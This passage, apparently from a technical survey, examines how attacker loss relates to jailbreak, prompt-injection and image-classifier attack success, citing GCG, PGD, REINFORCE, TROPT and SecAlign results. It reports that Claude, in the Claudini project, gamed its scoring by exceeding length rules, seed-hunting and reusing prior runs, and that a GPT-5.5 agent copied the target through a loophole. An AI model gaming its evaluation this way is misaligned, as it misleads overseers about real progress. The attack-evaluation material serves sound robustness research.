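The trajectory also shows whether an attack was still making progress when it ran out of budget. In the same test, GCG's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly for the rest of the 500 steps, so a longer run might have lowered it further. If a curve has been flat for hundreds of steps, more of the same search probably won't help, although a flat curve has several possible causes.

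Measuring attacker loss doesn't require a judge, or even a response from the model. Attacks such as GCG already compute the loss to choose their next step, so recording it adds almost no computation. The loss can also be measured for meaningless targets, such as the random token sequences in *Claudini*. But it only measures how likely the model is to produce the attacker's chosen target, and a model may comply in other words or write the target and then refuse.

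### Comparing attacks on one model

Attacker loss is most reliable for comparing attacks on the same model with the same prompt and target. A loss of 2 then means the same thing for every attack, and an attack that reaches it has made the target more likely than one that stops at 3.

Geisler and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, using time to measure effort. They ran their version of PGD, GCG and an older gradient-based method called GBDA on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 prompts. They converted the loss to the probability of the target and plotted the median against time. The median works here because the conversion doesn't change which run is in the middle. PGD reached the same results as GCG up to ten times faster.

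They also reported success rates on Vicuna after 60 seconds per prompt, using a phrase check as the judge. PGD succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD and GCG look almost equal at 60 seconds, and the difference in their speed is visible only in the curves. At the reported speeds, PGD took about 1,700 steps in that time and GCG took 18, so a comparison at equal step counts would have looked very different.

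Time is a rather unreliable measure, though. Geisler and colleagues ran PGD on 25 prompts at once and divided the total time by 25, so one minute per prompt means that the batch ran for 25 minutes. Someone attacking a single prompt would not get the full benefit. The team also tuned PGD and GBDA on Vicuna using 50 of the prompts, while limited memory forced them to run GCG with fewer candidates per step than its inventors had used. Time also depends on the quality of the code. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared their own implementation of GCG with a popular existing one. Both reached about the same average loss after 500 steps (0.60 and 0.63), but one took about 60 minutes and the other 149.

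### The TROPT benchmark

TROPT is a software library for attacks that search for a short text to insert into a model's input. In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif used it for a larger comparison that gave each method equal computation instead of equal time. They tested 14 search methods, which they call optimisers, on four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B). Each optimiser attacked each model with 15 harmful requests, three times per request from different random starting points, for 2,520 runs in all. Each run had 20 tokens to fill and could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly the computation used by one GCG run as originally published.

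For each combination of model, request and random start, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the 14 optimisers by the lowest loss each reached, with 1 as the best rank, and then averaged the ranks. The ranking therefore never compares losses from different models.

PAL and MAC performed best, with mean ranks of about 3 and 3.5. Both are variants of GCG, whose mean rank was about 4.5. MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, while PAL mainly changes how GCG samples its candidates. RAL, which replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers, had a mean rank of about 5. The gradient therefore helped PAL, but a well-tuned search without it did about as well as standard GCG. HotFlip, the oldest method, ranked last by a wide margin.

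To decide which gaps could be chance, Ben-Tov and Sharif used the Nemenyi test, which gives a critical difference. Two optimisers differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than

CD = q √( k(k + 1) / 6N )

where k is the number of optimisers, N is the number of rankings and q is a constant, about 3.35 for 14 optimisers at the usual 5% level. With four models, 15 requests and three starts, N is 180 and the critical difference is 1.48. By this test PAL was better than GCG, but PAL and MAC were tied, and so were GCG and RAL.

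PAL's lead over GCG only just exceeds the critical difference of 1.48, and the formula for that threshold treats all 180 rankings as independent. Three runs on the same request and model are not fully independent, since a target that is hard for an optimiser from one starting point is likely to be hard for it from another. Counting each pair of model and request once would reduce N to 60 and raise the critical difference to about 2.6, so PAL's lead would no longer be significant. The evidence that HotFlip ranks last is much stronger than the evidence that PAL ranks first.

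A method's mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. When Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL and MAC into a new optimiser and added it to the comparison, PAL's mean rank worsened to 3.49 and MAC's to 4.03, although neither had changed. The new optimiser's mean rank was 3.26, statistically tied with both. Ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are, so the benchmark also reports each optimiser's mean loss on each model.

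#### Smaller budgets

Each run's trajectory also gives its best loss at every smaller budget, so Ben-Tov and Sharif could repeat the ranking at those budgets without running more attacks. They measured agreement with the original ranking using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For 14 optimisers without ties, ρ can be converted into the typical number of places (the root mean square) by which an optimiser moves.

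| Compute cap (FLOPs) | ρ with the ranking at the full cap | Typical change in position |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.98 | 0.8 places |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.91 | 1.7 places |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.58 | 3.7 places |

PAL ranked first and HotFlip last at every budget, and MAC stayed in the top three. The order of the attacks between PAL and HotFlip changed a lot at the smallest budget, which is a thirtieth of the full one. The rankings come from the same runs cut off at different points, so some agreement is automatic, which makes the drop in agreement to 0.58 more striking.

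BEAST and a similar method, AdvDecoding, ranked higher at small budgets than at the full budget. Their loss fell quickly and then levelled off, and they are designed to stop when the text is complete, in some cases after using less than a tenth of the allowed computation. Comparing them with other methods at the full budget could therefore be unfair. Unused computation doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because they remained behind PAL, MAC and RAL even at the smaller budgets.

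#### Agreement with judged success

Ben-Tov and Sharif also used a judge, a language model trained for StrongREJECT scoring, to rate how harmful the responses were. The ranking of the 14 optimisers by average score closely matched their ranking by loss (|ρ| = 0.90). The agreement was 0.96 when the comparison instead used how much the model's actual responses overlapped with the target text. This is good evidence that lower losses were producing the intended responses, and that an evaluator can use the loss to screen out weak attacks before running a judge.

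The correlation compares 14 averages, each taken over 180 runs. Averaging can hide a weak relationship within the individual runs, so the correlation doesn't show that the loss predicts success on a particular request. It also doesn't establish the order of the best methods. With a ρ of 0.90, an optimiser's ranks on the two measures can still differ by about 1.8 places on average, and a few methods that are bad on both measures can account for much of a correlation this high. For example, PAL could have the lowest losses without having the highest judged success.

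The loss on one target also can't show whether a different target would have been a better choice. In another experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept MAC as the optimiser but replaced the usual affirmative opening with text from a version of the model whose refusals had been removed. When they tried the attack texts on 100 other requests, the median success score was more than 1.5 times as high as with the usual opening.

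Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used each method's published settings and acknowledge that tuning might change the results. In *Claudini*, tuning alone did lower one strong method's loss from 4.02 to 2.45. However, the 14 optimisers ranked in nearly the same order (ρ = 0.94) on jailbreaks and on a quite different task, pushing a planted passage to the top of search results. The second task needed no judge because the search ranking determined success.

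### Comparing models under one attack

Researchers also compare models by running the same attack on each and treating the model with the highest final loss as the most robust. This is less reliable than comparing attacks on one model, because the models may start from different losses, and the same loss may be further from success on one model than on another.

*SecAlign* (2024), a typical case, describes a defence against planted instructions (prompt injection). Its developers ran GCG on three versions of Llama 3 8B, trying to make each begin its response with "Hacked", and plotted the average loss. The loss quickly fell almost to zero on the undefended model and on one protected by StruQ, an earlier defence. On the SecAlign model, it levelled off above the starting loss of the attack on StruQ.

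The developers read this as a sign of greater robustness, and this case supports that reading better than most. All three versions split text into the same tokens, and the success criterion is almost identical to the target, so a low loss means that success is likely. However, SecAlign trains the model to make responses to planted instructions less probable, which tends to raise the attacker loss before any attack begins. The final loss depends on both this higher starting loss and how far the search then reduces it.

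The loss must also be computed on the prompt that the model receives. The SecAlign developers state that they attacked the model using the same prompt format as in the final test. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that the original code computed GCG's loss with one format and tested the result with another. In a replication on 50 examples, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B was 6% against SecAlign, up from 0% in the original results, and 42% against StruQ, up from 4%. SecAlign still did better than StruQ, but a loss curve computed on the wrong format can make any model look harder to attack than it is.

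Measuring how far the loss fell avoids penalising a model for starting from a low loss. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) compares models by the difference between the loss on an ordinary input and the loss on the input that GCG found, and treats a larger drop as a sign of greater vulnerability. But whether a given drop makes the attack succeed depends on the starting loss. A drop of 3 always makes the target 20 times as likely. If the loss falls from 10 to 7, the probability rises from about 0.005% to 0.09%, and the attack is still nowhere near success. If it falls from 3 to 0, the probability rises from 5% to near certainty. An evaluator comparing models should therefore report both the starting and the final loss.

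## Why attacker loss and success can disagree

Attacker loss depends on how probable one chosen answer is, while success depends on which answer the model gives. A low enough loss guarantees the chosen answer and a high enough loss rules it out, but for a wide range of losses in between, the model may or may not give that answer.

### What a loss value guarantees

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier with K classes to give an image a particular wrong label, and the attacker loss is minus the log-probability of that label. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the label has a probability above 50%, which no other label can match, so the attack has succeeded. If the loss is above ln K, the label has a probability below 1/K. The probabilities add up to 1, so some other label must have more than 1/K, and the attack has failed. The value of ln K is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and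 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

Between ln 2 and ln K, the outcome depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability. At a loss of 0.92, the chosen label has a probability of 40%. The attack succeeds if two other labels have 30% each, but fails if another label has 45%.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker loss is the log-probability of the correct label. With K classes, the attack must have succeeded if this loss is below −ln K, because the correct label then has a probability below 1/K and some other label must be more likely. The attack must have failed if the loss is above −ln 2, because the correct label then has a probability above 1/2. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attack may have succeeded or failed if the loss is between −2.30 and −0.69.

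A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of V tokens, so it works like a classifier with V classes. When an evaluator computes the loss of each target token, they assume the model has already written the earlier ones. If every token's loss is below ln 2, greedy decoding produces the whole target, because it writes the first token, which makes the assumption true for the second, and so on. But if any token's loss is above ln V, some other token is more likely at that position, and greedy decoding can't produce the whole target. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ln V is about 10.4.

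The mean loss per token is a much weaker guide. For a ten-token target, only a mean below 0.069 (a tenth of ln 2) guarantees the target, because a higher mean could come from a single token with a loss above ln 2. Only a mean above 10.4 (ln V) rules the target out, because only then must at least one token have a loss above ln V. The mean losses of 0.3 to 2.9 that Zou and colleagues reported for strings of about 16 tokens all lie between these two limits.

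### How an average can hide a refusal

Consider two attack texts for the same ten-token target. With the uneven text, the first target token has a loss of 3.0 and the other nine have a loss of 0.01 each. With the even text, all ten tokens have a loss of 0.5.

| Attack text | Mean loss | Highest token loss | Probability of first token | Probability of whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.31 | 3.0 | 5% | 4.5% |
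| Even | 0.50 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |

The uneven text has the lower mean loss. But a model with safety training usually gives most of the probability at the first position to a word that begins a refusal, such as "Sorry", so greedy decoding picks that word over a target token with a probability of 5%. The low losses on the other nine tokens make no difference, because they apply only to a response that has already begun with the target's first token. The even text succeeds because every token has a loss below 0.69, which means a probability above 50%, so greedy decoding picks each one.

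If the model samples its response instead, the text with uneven token losses is more than six times as likely to produce the target as the other text, so the mean loss ranks the two correctly. Averaging the token losses is therefore a problem under greedy decoding, where the highest token loss is more informative than the mean.

In 2024, two groups reported this problem in GCG. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) examined texts that had a low loss on Llama 2 7B but failed to make it comply. The model ranked the target token at or near the top at every position except the first, where it was more likely to begin a refusal. It then kept refusing.

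Liao and Sun also plotted the loss of the candidates that GCG tried for one request. Candidates with a lower loss succeeded more often, but some with a very low loss failed and many with a higher loss succeeded. Across 30 requests, the ASR was 20% when they tested only the candidate with the lowest loss, and 77% when they tested every candidate and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. On average, about 12,300 different candidates succeeded for each broken request.

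The rise from 20% to 77% overstates how much choosing attempts by loss lowers the ASR. GCG ran for 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step, so the 77% figure allows up to 256,000 attempts per request instead of one. The extra attempts would have raised the ASR even if loss predicted success well, and they also give the judges more chances to make a mistake.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) found a similar gap with far fewer attempts in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. Their attack had an ASR of 42% on Llama 2 7B when they chose the final text by loss alone. The ASR was 80% when they took 100 candidates from the whole run, used one judge to pick up to 20 that worked, and scored those with a second judge. It was still 78% with only one final text per request, although checking 100 candidates on the same model beforehand is almost the same as making 100 attempts.

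The other 2024 report, *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 texts every 25 steps and measured each text's success rate. The text with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate, either overall or among the last 50. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 50 texts and a limited number of requests, chance alone will often put another text first, even if loss predicts the underlying success rates well.

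#### Attempts to correct the average

An obvious remedy is to give the early tokens more weight. Zhou and colleagues give token i of a target with H tokens the weight

wᵢ = 0.5 + 0.5 cos( (i / H) · (π / 2) )

which falls from almost 1 on the first token to 0.5 on the last. However, their printed formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the weights only add the same constant to every loss and can't change which text has the lowest.

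They presumably meant to multiply the log-probabilities, but this wouldn't be enough in the example either. The weighted mean loss would be 0.38 for the uneven text and 0.50 for the even one, so the uneven text, which fails, would still look better. To reverse the order, the first token would need about 1.8 times the weight of each other token. Liao and Sun also tried giving more weight to the first few tokens and found that it did not reliably prevent refusals.

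With the full loss of Zhou and colleagues, the text with the lowest loss had the highest success rate of the last 50 texts. But this loss also penalises common refusal phrases, which may well explain the improvement.

Nurlanov and colleagues use a loss that follows greedy decoding more closely. Once the model's preferred token differs from the target, every later target token receives a large fixed penalty instead of its own loss. With a penalty of 10, the uneven text would score 3 + 9 × 10 = 93 and the even text 5, which ranks them correctly. In their experiments, however, the new loss made little difference. The ASR was 80% with it and 77% without it, with margins of error of one or two points. Both versions used a judge to choose among candidates, which may have left little for a better loss to correct.

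### The target is not the harm

Even if the loss perfectly predicted greedy decoding, it would only show whether the model will write the target. The attacker wants a harmful answer, and the target is a guess at how one would begin.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a text that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%, a loss of about 0.5 or less, but the model wrote the opening and then completed the response harmlessly. Zhou and colleagues list other ways this happens. One response contained the target followed by an apology and a refusal, another changed the subject after the target, and a third repeated the target sentence without answering.

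An attack can also succeed at a high loss, because the model may comply in words unlike the target. Geisler and colleagues saw responses that refused in their first sentences and then gave the answer. A jailbreak can therefore fail even when the loss is below ln 2 on every token, and succeed even when it is above ln V.

#### Optimising for harm directly

Geisler and colleagues replace the probability of one target with the probability that the response is harmful:

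P(harmful | x) = Σ p(y | x) · P(harmful | y)

The sum runs over all possible responses y. Suppose one attack text produces the target 60% of the time, and 5% of those responses and 1% of the others are harmful. The total probability of a harmful response is about 3%. A second text produces the target 10% of the time, and 80% of those responses and half of the others are harmful, which gives a total of 53%. The token-forcing loss is 0.51 for the first text and 2.30 for the second, so minimising it selects the first text even though the second is much more likely to produce a harmful response.

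There are too many possible responses to sum over, so at each step the attack obtains a few, and a judge scores them for harmfulness. The attack then looks for changes that make the responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. This method applies REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Token forcing is the special case in which the attack uses only the target response and always gives it the maximum score.

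The new objective is meant to be *consistent*, a term Geisler and colleagues take from Tramèr and colleagues. With a consistent loss, a better loss always means a stronger attack. Token forcing lacks this property, so an attack could fail even if the search found the lowest possible loss.

Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with both objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for up to 500 steps.

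| Model | ASR, token forcing | ASR, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 23% |

An evaluator who used only token forcing would have greatly overestimated the Llama models' robustness. The problem seems to be mainly how the attack chooses between candidates. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that changed tokens at random but used the REINFORCE objective to choose which candidates to keep did much better than standard GCG.

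This comparison favours REINFORCE because the same judge guided the attack and scored the final responses, so the attack may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. In a separate test, Geisler and colleagues used PGD with a different judge during the attack, and the ASR still rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B. On Llama 2 7B, it rose only from 17% to 22%.

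A REINFORCE step of GCG took about nine times as long as an ordinary one. But when Geisler and colleagues plotted success against running time for Llama 3 8B, the REINFORCE attacks still succeeded more often than standard GCG over most of the range.

One run on Llama 3 8B shows that the token-forcing loss can get worse while an attack is making progress. A randomly sampled response was first harmful at step 7, and the greedy response was harmful by step 17. The loss on the original target fell during the early steps but then rose, even as the sampled responses became more harmful.

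The REINFORCE loss is also a poor measure of progress. It compares each response with the others from the same step, so in its basic form it is zero whether all are harmless or all are equally harmful. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to help the search in these cases, but they warn that the loss is still not a consistent measure across a run. To choose the best step, they add 10 to the loss whenever the greedy response is not harmful, so the choice depends mostly on whether the attack has succeeded.

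An evaluator who wants a smoother measure could sample many responses at chosen optimisation steps and report the share that are harmful. This estimates P(harmful | x) directly, but it again relies on a judge, which can make errors.

### The same decisions at a different loss

Comparing losses across models causes a further problem, even when the target is exactly what the attacker wants. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. It then converts the logits z into probabilities:

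pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier labels an image with the class that has the highest logit. Multiplying every logit by ten preserves their order, so each image keeps its label and the same changes to an image still fool the classifier. But the probabilities become more extreme, which changes the attacker loss.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the correct class's logit exceeds the wrong class's logit by a margin m. The attacker loss towards the wrong class is ln(1 + exp(m)), which is 2.13 for a margin of 2. The last column of the table below gives the loss after an attack has reversed the margin, so that the wrong class leads by the same amount.

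| Logits | Margin | Loss before the attack | Loss after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by ten | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Original | 2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Multiplied by ten | 20 | 20.0 | 0.00 |

The three classifiers are equally robust, but the starting loss makes the last one look by far the hardest to attack. The amount the loss falls is also misleading, because the drops are 0.2, 2 and 20. With two classes, ln K is ln 2, so a loss of 0.69 separates success from failure for all three classifiers, but the distance from 0.69 can't be compared between them.

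With greedy decoding, two language models can write the same responses but have different losses because training has made one model's probabilities more extreme. With sampling, multiplying the logits changes how often the model writes each response. The loss then still gives the probability of the target, provided the evaluator computes it at the temperature used for sampling. Mean loss per token is also harder to compare across models, because they may split the same target into different numbers of tokens. A summed loss of 4 is a mean of 0.50 over eight tokens but 0.33 over twelve.

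#### Margin losses and DLR

One way to avoid some of these problems is to use the margin itself as the attacker loss:

margin loss = logit of the correct class − highest other logit

Researchers often call this the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and Uesato and colleagues minimised it. Its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded, so it removes the uncertain range between ln 2 and ln K. But it still depends on the scale of the logits, as the example's margins of 0.2, 2 and 20 show.

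Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference between logits. In the form that the attacker minimises, it is

DLR = (logit of the correct class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct class has the 5, DLR is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives 20 / 40, which is still 0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change DLR either, because the constant cancels in both subtractions. DLR is between 0 and 1 when the predicted label is correct and negative when it is wrong. DLR needs at least three classes.

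An attack uses its loss to choose each step, so a badly scaled loss can make the attack fail, as well as making its progress hard to read. Croce and Hein ran PGD on one CIFAR-10 classifier after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The classifier's decisions were the same each time, but it looked much more robust with its original logits, which were so large that the gradients failed numerically.

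They also compared losses on 43 models trained to resist small changes to every pixel. With their improved version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% using cross-entropy (minus the log-probability of the correct label, which the attack maximises), 49.5% using the margin loss and 48.5% using DLR. On individual models, the margin loss overestimated robust accuracy by up to 21 percentage points compared with DLR, and its estimate was never more than five points lower.

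Very small logits can also weaken an attack. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, tested 19 CIFAR-10 models, including one that never gave any label a probability above 51%. Its robust accuracy was 52.3% against attacks using cross-entropy, 47.8% with the margin loss and 21.3% with DLR. Rescaling the logits to a fixed range before applying cross-entropy reduced it to 18.3%, so most of the apparent robustness came from the scale of the logits. Further changes to the loss reduced it to 7.5%.

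The choice of loss mattered much less on most of the other models. The margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on 16 of the 19, though never by more than 1.1 points. DLR is therefore useful mainly for avoiding occasional large errors.

Using more than one loss can make an attack stronger. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a CIFAR-100 network with the same number of steps but different losses. The network's robust accuracy was 44.1% under cross-entropy, 39.6% under DLR, and 39.0% when the attack started the search with cross-entropy and then switched to DLR. A targeted version of DLR, which tries several wrong labels in turn, gave 38.8% but took almost six times as long.

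DLR doesn't make losses fully comparable across models, because it also depends on the third-highest logit. If the logits were 5, 3 and 2.9 instead of 5, 3 and 1, the margin would still be 2 but DLR would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. DLR also doesn't measure how much an image must change to close the margin. A model with a DLR of 0.5 may need a larger change than one with a DLR of 0.9 if the first model's logits respond less to changes in the pixels. The smallest change that fools each classifier is a better measure for comparing them.

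### Loss on one request and success on others

Attackers and researchers often develop an attack on a few requests and then use it on many more. A low loss on the first few may be only weak evidence that the attack will succeed on the others.

*Claudini* contains an example of this disagreement. In the project, AI agents designed new attack algorithms and compared them with existing ones. One test used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a message is safe. The researchers recorded each method's loss on a single training request, then its loss and ASR on 40 held-out requests, which were not used in development. Methods v53 and v100 are the best from two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6, and the other three come from earlier research.

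| Method | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| v100 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| v53 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

Training loss ranks these methods almost backwards compared with ASR. TAO had the lowest training loss and the lowest ASR, while v100 had 13 times TAO's training loss and the highest ASR. Held-out loss ranks all five correctly. The exact order is not very certain, since 75% and 80% of 40 requests differ by only two requests, and the researchers chose v53 and v100 for their high held-out ASRs. But the gap between these two and the older methods is large.

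Held-out loss works well here partly because the target was the complete output the attacker wanted, a verdict that the message was safe. Producing the target was therefore the same as succeeding. The evaluation also used greedy decoding, so the ln 2 limit gives a minimum success rate. Losses can't be negative, so if their mean over the 40 requests is 0.23, at most a third of the requests can have a loss of 0.69 or more. The attack must succeed on the rest:

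ASR ≥ 1 − (mean loss / ln 2)

This calculation guarantees an ASR of at least 67% for v100 and 47% for v53, and the actual rates were higher. It guarantees nothing for the other three methods because their mean losses are all above 0.69. It applies only if the losses are sums over the target's tokens, as *Claudini* defines them.

Relying on training loss is riskier when a person or program is trying hard to reduce it. In one case, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It made the attack text longer than the rules allowed, searched for random seeds that happened to give a low loss, and started each run from the best text of the previous one. Training loss fell sharply, but these tricks did not work on the held-out requests.

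Ordinary tuning, in which researchers automatically adjusted the settings of existing methods, had a milder version of the same problem. In another test, where the methods had to make a model output random sequences of tokens, tuning lowered the strongest method's training loss by 2.1 but its held-out loss by only 1.6.

Even held-out loss can be misleading if the task has a loophole. The attack text in the random-token test was longer than the target, and an agent using GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the target itself into the starting text. This method had a held-out loss of 0.04, compared with 0.24 and 0.26 for the best methods from two other agents, but copying the target hadn't produced a better search. On Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the method did worse than the tuned versions of existing methods.

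The methods that were real improvements did transfer to a new model and task. The best Claude method from the random-token test succeeded on all 50 held-out prompts against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while the best tuned existing method succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed the Claude method on other models, without using planted instructions.

### When loss is a fair proxy

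Loss is most reliable when success means only producing the target, such as a class label, an exact string or a response that begins with "Hacked". The ln 2 and ln V limits then apply directly to success under greedy decoding. The evaluator still has to compute the loss on the exact input the model will receive, with requests that were not used to tune the attack.

For jailbreaks, the loss still helps screen out weak attacks on a single model, as in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, but a judge has to decide whether an individual attack worked.

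Evaluators can test whether loss is a fair proxy for attack success by grouping their runs on one model by final loss and calculating the success rate in each group. If success rises steadily as loss falls, loss is a reasonable way to rank attacks on that model. Repeating the test on a second model shows whether loss can also be used to compare the two models. If runs that end at a loss of about 1 succeed 70% of the time on one model and 20% on the other, ranking the models by loss would be a mistake.

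## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

Suppose an attack runs for 1,000 steps without succeeding, and its loss stops falling after step 50. The model may have no weakness within the perturbation budget, or it may have one that the search missed. In both cases the attack success rate (ASR) is zero and the loss is flat after step 50, so the evaluator has to check whether the search was working.

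### Why a search can fail

The best-known cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't show the attack how to lower the loss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes this unavoidable. They found three forms of it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable.
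- Stochastic gradients vary from one computation to the next, because the defence adds randomness.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, often because the defence runs the input through a network many times.

Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, and reduced the accuracy of four to zero. The designers did not always intend to mask the gradients.

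Gradients can also vanish because computers store numbers with limited precision. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, trace this to the gap Δ between a classifier's highest and second-highest logits. When the label is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum over the other labels, each weighted by its probability. None of these probabilities can exceed e^(−Δ). In single precision, the usual format, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Once Δ exceeds about 103, every weight rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change any pixels. The threshold for Δ is about 17 in half precision and 744 in double precision.

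One CIFAR-10 classifier had logit gaps in the thousands. Its accuracy was 81.30% without an attack and 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy. When Yu and Xu rescaled the logits to make the gap about 1 before computing the loss, robust accuracy fell to 40.06%, with the same network and number of steps. Double precision would not have helped much, since the gaps were also far above 744. This was an extreme case; on the other 18 CIFAR-10 models they tested at 8/255, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points.

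Yu and Xu attribute these smaller drops to rounding errors, which grow as an image gets close to changing its label. In one run with cross-entropy, the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label levelled off just above zero, while with the rescaled loss it went below zero. A run that stalls just short of success may therefore be a failed attack rather than a sign of robustness. But rounding may not be the reason, because PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy in half, single and double precision. Rescaling also changes how much each wrong label contributes to the gradient, which could explain why the attack improved.

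An attack can also have too few steps or steps of the wrong size. Tramèr and colleagues criticised an evaluation that used ten steps of size ε/10. With those settings, a pixel can reach the edge of its budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction.

Finally, the software may be faulty. The tokenisation errors that *AdversariaLLM* corrected are one example. In another, the PGD code in the four most popular Python libraries for attacking image classifiers returned the last image of a run, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues discovered this in 2022 (*Indicators of Attack Failure*), after many evaluations had used those libraries.

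### PGD's loss levels off early

A large number of steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss soon levelled off unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps did not give better results, so most of the 1,000 steps achieved very little.

APGD, a version of PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. In these tests, APGD reached a better loss than PGD at every budget, so PGD had levelled off before reaching the best loss available.

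On most models, APGD reduced robust accuracy only modestly more than PGD with the best fixed step size. The average difference over 43 models was 0.8 points when both attacks used cross-entropy and 1.9 points when both used the DLR loss.

An APGD attack's loss trajectory also depends on its step budget. APGD can first reduce its step size after 22% of the budget, so a 1,000-step run keeps its largest step size for 220 steps, while a 25-step run can reduce it after six. The longer run improves more slowly at first but finishes with a better loss. An evaluator therefore can't use step 25 of a 1,000-step run to judge how well a 25-step APGD attack would do, because that works only for attacks that behave the same way whatever their budget.

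### Six indicators of a failed search

Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic tests for these problems. The evaluator runs two of them on a few images before the attack starts.

*Unavailable gradients* gives a warning if the gradient is exactly zero or computing it causes an error. The remedy is to replace the faulty component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

*Unstable predictions* measures how much the loss jumps around near an image. The evaluator computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it, then takes

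V = average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|

with a maximum of 1. A value of 10% or more gives a warning. The remedy is to average the loss over many random variations, so that the noise largely cancels out.

Two more indicators use the record of the attack. One, *silent success*, flags a run that found an input that fooled the model but ended on one that didn't. The fix is to make the code return the best input found.

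*Incomplete optimisation* checks whether the best-so-far loss was still falling at the end. For a run of n steps,

D = (best loss at step n − 10 − best loss at step n) / (highest best-so-far loss − lowest)

A D of 1% or more gives a warning. If the best-so-far loss starts at 4.0 and falls to 1.5 by step 90 and 1.2 by step 100, D is 0.3 / 2.8, or about 11%, and the attack needs more steps or larger steps. However, a run that got stuck early passes this test, because its loss isn't changing at the end either.

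The *transfer failure* check applies when the evaluator attacks a simplified copy of the model, usually because gradients can't pass through part of the defence. It flags an attack that fools the copy but not the real model. The evaluator can fix this by designing an attack that accounts for the whole defence.

*Unconstrained attack failure* gives a warning when the attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change. The search must then be stuck, and the remedy is to use a different loss. Pintor and colleagues could at least partly automate most of the other remedies, but choosing a new loss or adapting an attack to a defence still takes human judgement.

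They tested the indicators on more than 15 models, including image classifiers, malware detectors and a system that recognises spoken keywords. The table shows the robust accuracy of seven defended image classifiers on 100 images each, under the original attack, two versions of APGD, and the original attack after the researchers fixed the problems that the indicators found.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Fixed attack |
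|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of attacked images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
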